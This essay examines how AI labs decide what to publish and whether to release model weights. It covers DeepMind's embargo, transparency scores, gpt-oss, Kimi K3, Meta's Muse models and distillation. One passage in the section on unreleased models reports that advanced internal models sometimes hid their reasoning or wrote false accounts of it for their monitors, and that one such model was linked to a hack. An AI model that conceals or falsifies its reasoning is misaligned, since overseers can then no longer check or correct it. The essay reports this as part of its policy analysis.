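In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's summary of the story, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the aim was to protect the company's lead. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that, according to the same story, DeepMind had imposed a six-month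 embargo on generative AI papers it considered "strategic" and required researchers to convince several members of staff before they could publish.

DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. This statement and the scientists' account can both be true, since a team that has to wait six months can still publish.

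An embargo with a fixed end is milder than withholding by default, because the paper can come out later without anyone having to give a special reason. A six-month embargo also lasts about as long as OpenAI's staged release kept GPT-2 from the public. Requiring researchers to convince several colleagues is closer to withholding by default, because they have to argue for publication.

Former staff also said that DeepMind had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. Trade secrecy cannot justify that wariness, because a comparison unfavorable to Gemini may contain nothing a competitor could copy. Customers would also have good reason to want the comparison.

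Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now so readily release anything as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. That may be too pessimistic, because the embargo reportedly applies to strategic work on generative AI, which might not have included the original AlphaFold.

Companies have a commercial reason to be careful about publishing. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on how rarely AI startups publish, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta, also cited in the report, gave the example of Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented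 parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it.

### Safety research that stays internal

Labs leave some of their research on making AI safe unpublished, but the evidence is mostly personal accounts, which conflict. If labs withheld research only to avoid helping rivals build more powerful systems, they would still publish most of their safety work.

*On closed-door AI safety research* collects several statements about how much of its safety research OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

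Both could be right. French-Owen was describing safety work that dealt mostly with practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and help with bioweapons, while Gao was describing the much smaller field of existential risk. A company could publish most of its research in that field and still leave most of its safety work unpublished.

The accounts of pressure from above are harder to reconcile. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao had not felt such pressure but warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring it. An unnamed former policy researcher said that approval had come to require more steps and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A former member of the team working to control highly advanced AI remembered being mostly free to publish,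 though OpenAI has since disbanded that team.

A prominent Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A second researcher later said that staff were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. Anthropic passes the test of motive on this account, but both sources are anonymous employees of the company.

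These statements make it very likely that frontier labs keep some safety research internal, but outsiders can't tell how much. They have no list of finished projects to compare with the published papers, and the people who agree to talk may not be typical. Much of the unpublished work may be dull. A researcher who has made a small engineering improvement to a safety filter may see no point in spending weeks on a paper about it, especially when a product release is approaching.

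Labs might also withhold research for more troubling reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a lab might want to keep an effective safety method secret if it considered the method too expensive to use, but the paper gives no known case. The nearest evidence comes from the self-driving car industry, where people interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues in 2025 regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Car buyers already pay for safety, so the incentive to keep safety knowledge private may be weaker in AI for now.

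Labs can also share safety findings with each other without publishing them. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. As publicly described, the agreement does not appear to cover the labs' methods for making models safer, which another lab's safety team would most want.

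### How much less do labs publish?

The leading companies have become more secretive, but the field as a whole has not. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of conference papers offering code was still rising in 2024. Two recent studies give some idea of how much the leading companies have pulled back.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose a model's size or the sources of its training data. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies were most opaque about their training data, the computing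 power used in training, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy.

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was the first edition to change the indicators, and the new ones are harder to meet. It also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. This comparison is still imperfect because some companies from 2024 were missing in 2025.

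The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The Index team gathered the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so a company can lose points by declining to take part even if it is otherwise no more secretive than before.

Still, some of the decline is real. The startup AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, with OpenAI down 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The other two, IBM and Writer, both business suppliers, improved. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture. OpenAI had left these details out of its GPT-4 report two years earlier.

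The Index also covers matters such as usage policies, so a company can score high without publishing much research. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their main models but averaged only 30.

According to 许, a 2026 study by John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues counted papers from all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at over $1 billion) that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. They included a paper only if its first or corresponding author was at the company, as a sign that the company had contributed substantially. That left 2,077 publications, made up of 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had no qualifying publications.

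The top 5% of companies (about 16) received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's about 4,500 employees had five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

Ioannidis had been among the first to question the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, the blood-testing company that turned out to be a fraud, and he wanted to know whether AI startups showed a similar pattern. The comparison is a little unfair to them because his team did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their models and release code or data. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face pointed out that peer review can take months or years, far too long for a startup. He thinks it matters little whether results appear in a journal or on a blog, as long as the company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check and build on them.

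The study also leaves out Google and Meta, which are not private startups and have published a great deal of AI research. It cannot show that unicorns have become more secretive, because a company that has never published anything has not reduced its publishing.

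## How do labs decide whether to release model weights?

Labs usually decide whether to release a model's weights separately from whether to publish the paper describing it, and many publish the paper but keep the weights. They can't take back either one once it is public. But a team that reads the paper still has to collect data, rent computers and train its own model, whereas anyone who downloads the weights has a finished model.

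A lab that runs the bug-finding model as a service can guard against misuse by training it to refuse certain requests, screening what users type and what the model answers, keeping logs, and closing the accounts of people who seem to be planning an attack. If the lab releases the weights, only the trained refusals remain, and a user can remove them by training the model further on examples in which it complies.

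People who favor open release see this loss of control as an advantage because no single company can control who uses the model or how, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* explains. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, adapt it to its own work, and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or closes. Researchers can examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

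### Closed weights

As of July 2026, Anthropic had refused to release any open-weight model, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights.

This explains why Anthropic withholds the weights of its strongest models, but not why it withholds the rest. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and Anthropic's earliest models are far weaker than models anyone can now download, so releasing one would add almost nothing to what an attacker can do. Anthropic may have commercial reasons, since weights also reveal a model's architecture, or perhaps nobody at the company has made the case for releasing an old model.

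### Vetted researchers and the LLaMA leak

Meta tried a compromise in February 2023. It announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and people who had never applied were soon running LLaMA on their own computers.

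When a lab shares weights, any recipient can release them to everyone. Conjecture's arithmetic about secrets also applies to weights. If 500 researchers each have a 99% chance of keeping the weights to themselves, the chance that all of them do is below 1%. Vetting could still work with a handful of recipients, or if researchers used the model on the lab's computers without receiving the weights.

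Despite the leak, Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, to the public that July and allowed most businesses to use them.

### Testing for the worst a user could do

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI knew that users could remove the safeguards, so it tested how dangerous the larger of the two models could be made. It trained that model further to comply with harmful requests and to do well at biology and hacking tasks. The resulting version stayed below the level of capability that OpenAI's safety framework classes as high, and OpenAI concluded that this version added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models.

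This is a better test than checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests on release day. But it only works if OpenAI's testers are at least as skilled as later attackers, who will have better training methods and can apply them to the same weights.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models to judge its *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A lab that relies on marginal risk can release more dangerous models as its competitors do the same. OpenAI used the same reasoning for the last step of the GPT-2 release, when the model it used for comparison was its own. The models it compared with gpt-oss came from other developers, so OpenAI could not have kept them off the internet by being more careful.

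### Routine release in China

Several Chinese developers routinely release the weights of their best models. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention to the practice with its R1 model in early 2025. The most consequential example so far is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI.

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on 17 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later. It had set the date for the weights in advance, although the delay resembles a staged release. The model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), counted down to 27 July and offered to email people when the weights were public. Moonshot also published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure with the weights, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

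Moonshot had a good business reason for releasing K3's weights. Three days after the launch, it ran out of computing power and had to stop taking new subscriptions. US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese labs can get. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, explained that a lab in this position can publish its weights and let other companies run the model on their own hardware. The lab gains influence among developers and can still sell access itself.

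Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, on the day Moonshot released the weights. The weights fill 1.56 terabytes, so few people can run the model at home. Most users will go through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers.

The license also protects Moonshot's income. A company that sells access to hosted models and has revenue above $20 million over any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially. For K2, the previous year's model, Moonshot had only required large commercial users to display the model's name. Moonshot now calls K3 "open weight" rather than open source, a choice Willison approved of.

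None of this shows how Moonshot weighed the risk of misuse. An assessment covered by Axios gave three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, failing marks for safety frameworks because they had published none. They may test their models privately, but outsiders can't know what result, if any, would lead them to withhold a model.

### Meta's change of course

For a time Meta defended open weights as a matter of principle. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He used "open source" to mean models with public weights. Time reported that he thought most of the critics' concerns about serious harm from powerful open models were unfounded.

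He had left himself a way out, however. On a podcast that year, as Fortune (2025) recalled, he said it might not be safe to open-source a model if its capabilities changed significantly. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. Its main releases since then have been mixed:

| 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Public |
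| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | No decision announced at launch |
| October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October | Muse Spark Open | Public |

Meta withheld Muse Spark's architecture and code as well as its weights, although Quartz reported that the company hoped to open later versions. In August, Zuckerberg said Meta would resume releasing "some" open models. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small 30-billion-parameter model, and promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

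On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, as it had promised. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end desktop computers. Three days earlier, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, then stated the new policy that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as giving "both safety and capabilities" as the reasons. The second reason is ambiguous, since a more capable model is both more dangerous to release and more valuable to keep.

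Meta still releases weights, but by default it withholds those of its best models. Constantin contrasted Wang's statement with an interview five weeks earlier, in which Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. The two positions are compatible if Zuckerberg meant release in any form, because the public can use Muse Wonder without its weights. They are harder to reconcile with his 2024 argument, which was about who controls the models.

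Meta's safety case for Muse Spark Open is also hard to judge. In an April safety report, Meta (2026) found the original Muse Spark acceptable for release in the company's own service, Meta AI, partly because of that service's safeguards. Those safeguards don't apply when people download the weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) described extra safety training for the open version and reported that this version met the company's thresholds for release. The extra training helps with ordinary users, but a determined user can undo it. Meta published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so anyone could download the model before the full report was available.

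### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration began to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. Officials were especially concerned about *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. They suspected Chinese labs had used it to copy American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for what he called theft.

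On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral, published an open letter against such restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 2 August there were 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, but Anthropic was not among them. (Willison credits Microsoft with organizing the letter, and Masnick credits NVIDIA.)

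NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Its signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers would find and fix more flaws than one company could. They pointed out that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They wanted the government to pursue unlawful copying through distillation without restricting distillation itself, which is a common research technique.

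The companies that signed the letter opposed government restrictions on open weights but did not commit to releasing their own. Google and OpenAI still withhold the weights of their most capable models, and Meta closed Muse Wonder less than three months after signing. Days before the letter, OpenAI had been warning policymakers about distillation. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

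Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He most feared an authoritarian state having more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not that state's models were open. He thought the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military.

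He proposed three measures instead:

1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Act against distillation on an industrial scale.
3. Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, could be exempt from the tests. Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared they would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to deploy.

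Anthropic's critics thought this amounted to a ban. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had accused the company of using safety to protect its business. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American labs from competition but denied that this had ever been his goal. Masnick claimed in his headline that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He argued that distillation, much like training on published text, is a way of learning from other people's work, and thought it absurd for AI companies to call it theft when they had trained their own models on whatever they could find. Other advocates of open models worried that rules against distillation could become "de facto restrictions" on open weights, even for models that developers had built independently.

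Mandatory testing could have a similar effect. Suppose a test shows that the bug-finding model can break into well-protected networks. A lab that hosts the model can still sell it by blocking dangerous requests and limiting its strongest abilities to customers it has checked. A lab that publishes the weights can't rely on these measures, because users could remove the restrictions. A rule that set the same requirements for open and closed models could therefore prevent the open release of every model above some level of capability.

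Weaker models could stay open under the rule, so Amodei's claim that he does not want to ban open-weight models "as a category" would still be true, but the critics would be right about the strongest models. The number of models affected would depend on where regulators set the threshold and on research into making open weights safer. Amodei mentioned work by Anthropic and another company, AE Studio, on modular training strategies that might help.

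The signatories wrote favorably of "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and of protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They differed from Amodei mainly on timing. He wanted test results before release, whereas their wording suggests that restrictions should wait until someone can show harm. Waiting is reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, but by the time someone shows that open weights are being used to cause harm, the people responsible already have copies that the developer can't withdraw.

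The signatories' comparison with open-source software has a related weakness. A web server's owner installs volunteers' fixes because the flaws put the owner at risk, but people who use a model to attack others can keep the old version after volunteers fix it. Outside scrutiny can still improve the next model and help defenders anticipate attacks.

### Models that a lab may never release

The July dispute was about whether the public should be able to download a model or only use it through a service. By then, labs also had models that the public could not use at all.

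Some unreleased models were ordinary experiments. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which it used heavily for coding, generating data and tasks the model carries out on its own. The company told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory versions it did not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The fact that a lab has a stronger internal model is therefore not evidence that it thinks the model too dangerous for the public.

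OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model that month for safety reasons, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" risk level in its safety framework. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, but that it would still release the model broadly soon. It planned to limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI could restrict access in this way only because it had kept the weights.

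By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that such measures would be enough for the next models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests, the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

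Some of the sources thought researchers could solve these problems. Others wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, or to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. There were enough sources to show that employees disagree, but they were anonymous and may not have been typical of their colleagues, so it is unclear how many employees share each view. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

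An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. There is already evidence for the first point, as Mills reported that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, but the model can still do damage while the lab's staff test it or use it to write code, and outsiders are less likely to notice a problem.

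Keeping the best models inside a few companies would also give those companies abilities that nobody else has, which is close to what Zuckerberg called dangerous. One proposal is to let outsiders benefit through narrower products for science, mathematics and business. Labs already do something similar when they publish a model's results. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. Sharing results without the model works less well for products such as business advice, because a customer may have no independent way to tell whether the advice is right.

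Guests at the Partnership on AI's dinner in 2019 suggested that if a model can be dangerous even without being released, a lab has to make some of its safety decisions before the model exists. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

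## How much does each published artifact help others catch up?

To match a rival's model, a lab needs computers, skilled staff and knowledge of how to build one like it. A rival's publications supply mainly the knowledge, unless they include the weights. Ben Cottier tried to quantify this in 2022 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, where diffusion means the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. He studied GPT-3 and eight similar models, and asked what had helped or held back each developer. The models and prices in his study are out of date, but his way of separating the artifacts is still useful.

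### What GPT-3's followers gained

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's architecture and hyperparameters, but OpenAI withheld the training code, the full dataset and the weights. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020. Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and in May 2022 offered the weights of its version, OPT-175B, to researchers who applied. Cottier first judged OPT-175B about as good as GPT-3 but later accepted that it was probably much worse.

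He worked from papers, code repositories, a training logbook and conversations with researchers. Where he could not calculate a range, he estimated one that he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Artifact | Who it affected | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of GPT-3 | Google and DeepMind | Sped up by 6 months | 1–18 months |
| Hyperparameters | Anyone copying GPT-3 | Saved 8% of computing | 1–20% |
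| Training code, withheld | EleutherAI | Would have saved 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Training code, withheld | Meta | Would have saved 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Data and the code to prepare it, withheld | EleutherAI | Cost 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| Weights of GPT-3-like models, two years late | People building on them | Sped up by 2 weeks | 0–2 months |

Cottier based his estimates for code on how long each project took. EleutherAI's volunteers, mostly part-time, worked on their code from December 2020 until they released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. He reasoned that working code from OpenAI would have saved them a good part of that time. Meta's engineers had less time to save, because they were more experienced and their logbook covers only about 11 weeks. For data, removing duplicates from EleutherAI's dataset had taken several days, and Cottier guessed that all the work on the dataset took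 at least ten times as long.

The artifact that is hardest for a lab to withhold has the largest effect in the table. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 had given DeepMind an "organizational push" to build larger models. Cottier could not tell how much of the six months came from the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge. But even if a lab hides its method, announcing a surprising result may give its strongest rivals much of what they need to catch up.

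### From 8% to a dollar figure

Cottier's hyperparameter estimate is the easiest to check, because he published each step. He first asked what share of a project's computing goes into finding good settings. His own guess was 35%. A researcher who had trained large models in industry told him it was maybe 10%, and he gave that answer three times the weight of his own:

(3 × 10% + 35%) ÷ 4 ≈ 16%

He then halved the result to 8%, because a follower without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of another published model. He had estimated that Meta spent $6 million on computing for OPT-175B, including trial runs, and 8% of that is $480,000. When he combined the ranges instead of the single figures, he got a central estimate of $440,000, with a 90% range from $68,000 to $1.6 million. The central estimate rests on one man's guess and one interview.

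Training runs have grown since then. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and more speculatively 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. If the saving grew in proportion, it would be worth about $8 million to someone copying K2.5 and $92 million to someone copying GPT-5. Cheaper computing would reduce both figures.

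The 8% may also have changed. Anyone can now download dozens of strong models and see their architectures, so one more lab's settings add less than GPT-3's did. But developers now put models through long later stages of training, which have their own settings. Experiments also take up more of the budget. Cottier assumed that a project used about three times as much computing as its final run, whereas Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend far more on experiments than on final runs. A list of what a rival had tried and abandoned might save these developers more than the rival's final settings would. A reasonable guess for the saving on a frontier run in 2026 is tens of millions of dollars, but it could be wrong by a factor of ten.

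### Why the weights seemed to matter less

Cottier's main finding was that published details of the method had spread GPT-3's capabilities more than the release of code, data or weights. Timing partly explains this. OpenAI published its method immediately, while the first comparable weights came two years later from other developers. By then Google and DeepMind had better models and little use for a copy of GPT-3. If OpenAI had released the weights in May 2020, the result might have been different.

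Cottier doubted that it would have helped anyone build a *more advanced* model, because the main obstacle was computing, which he estimated made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries. EleutherAI, for example, had GPT-3's hyperparameters, free software from other companies and donated computers, but those computers provided only about a sixth of the computing used for GPT-3, and its model was significantly weaker.

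An artifact also helps a lab less if the lab already has something like it. Google had its own training code, so Cottier was 90% confident that code published a year or more late would speed up a leading developer's next model by no more than a month. Unless the code is published, a volunteer group has to write its own or do without. New ideas help well-resourced labs more, since the lab with the most engineers and computers can use them soonest. A lab that publishes its ideas but keeps its code private may therefore hold back students and small companies more than the competitors it worries about.

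Cottier thought OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. In his view, both delays probably also slowed others down significantly.

### DeepSeek publishes a recipe

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a later test of how much a published method helps others catch up. R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first prominent reasoning model, o1, a few months earlier without explaining how it was trained. DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on its training procedure.

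*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by training an ordinary language model using only *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for keeping its working in a marked section. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with training on worked examples.

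The algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same question. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then shifts the model toward the right answers, and DeepSeek doesn't need a second network to estimate how well the model should do.

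DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or the configurations of its training stages, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues noted in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives an idea of how much such omissions hold others back. The team applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, a public model that DeepSeek had also used in an experiment. The resulting model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students, while DeepSeek's had scored 47%.

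The team then found the problems one at a time. For instance, if all 16 answers to a question are right, each one's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The last of several fixes replaced such questions with ones of medium difficulty and raised the system's score from 42% to 50%. The finished system beat DeepSeek's result in half as many training steps. The team published it with the code and data on 17 March, about eight weeks after R1.

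That month, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reported a better result than DeepSeek's on the same base model, using an older algorithm and a tenth of the training steps. If an older algorithm worked as well, the valuable part of DeepSeek's paper may have been the news that simple rewards were enough. But both teams used a model far smaller than R1, so neither had reproduced the full system. *Ring-Zero* (2026) has since applied the approach to a trillion-parameter model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats R1's pipeline as the standard reference for this kind of training.

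So far this supports Cottier, since a method published early spread within weeks. But the strongest labs had barely needed it. Epoch AI notes that several followed o1 within months, and its author had heard secondhand that Anthropic took about two weeks. A small academic team also built a rival to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in seven months from a high-level description of the design. The rival scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

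### Learning from another model's answers

For small teams training models of around 32 billion parameters, R1's answers were far more useful than the training method DeepSeek published. DeepSeek distilled R1 by collecting 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked reasoning, and training smaller models to imitate them. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on the AIME when distilled this way, against 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone.

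Hugging Face's *Open R1*, an attempt to rebuild the whole pipeline in public, had a similar result. Hugging Face planned to reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models, then repeat the pure reinforcement learning, and finally repeat the full multi-stage training. By 10 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release, models trained on the project's new collection of R1's solutions matched DeepSeek's distilled models in mathematics. Hugging Face declared the first step complete in May, with a small model that scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's on the AIME (52.7% to 51.3%) but lower on another mathematics test (89.0% to 93.5%). The project's log doesn't list the other two steps as complete.

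R1's weights were public, which made its answers cheap to collect. But anyone who can use a model can save what it writes, so a lab that publishes nothing and only sells access can still help rivals catch up. Google has complained that someone sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to work out how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax alone may have gathered 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, while DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distill R1. The companies making these accusations want their rivals stopped, but the R1 results show that distillation works.

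It is less clear how much computing distillation saves. Epoch AI tentatively concluded from several cases that it could reduce a lab's computing needs several-fold, but probably not by the tenfold that would make up for the typical shortage at a Chinese lab. Smaller student models benefit less. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME. Distilled models may also do better on familiar tests than on new work, and a lab that wants a strong reasoning model still has to do some reinforcement learning itself. Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly thinks distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of American ones but not level with them.

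A lab can guard against distillation by refusing suspicious customers or keeping its best model to itself, but both reduce its revenue. Withholding a paper loses little revenue by comparison, so distillation is harder to prevent than publication.

### Staff moves and theft

Researchers take what they know to their next employer, whether or not it has been published. Several of the people who built GPT-3, for example, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Epoch AI points out that people move in both directions between rich and poor labs, so these moves may not, on balance, help labs that are behind. Nobody has estimated how many months of catching up one such move saves.

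Cottier knew of no theft or leak among the models he studied, and two people who worked on security at Anthropic could not think of a case either. But a successful thief would probably leave no public trace, and Cottier expected the temptation to steal models to grow as they improved. LLaMA's weights leaked the following year. Theft gives a follower everything an open release would, so if it is common, withholding weights has smaller benefits than it appears to.

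### How far behind are the open models?

The usual way to measure the gap is to take the best open-weight model and find the date when a closed model first did as well. By this measure, open models are a few months behind:

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
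| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking and security tasks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

The two general estimates from Epoch AI average over several models and months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that each model can complete with a 50% success rate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also measured the gap in cyber abilities and found that it had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

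*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figure, which is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka also calculated the lag on the day each model's weights were released: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. The lag has not steadily grown or shrunk.

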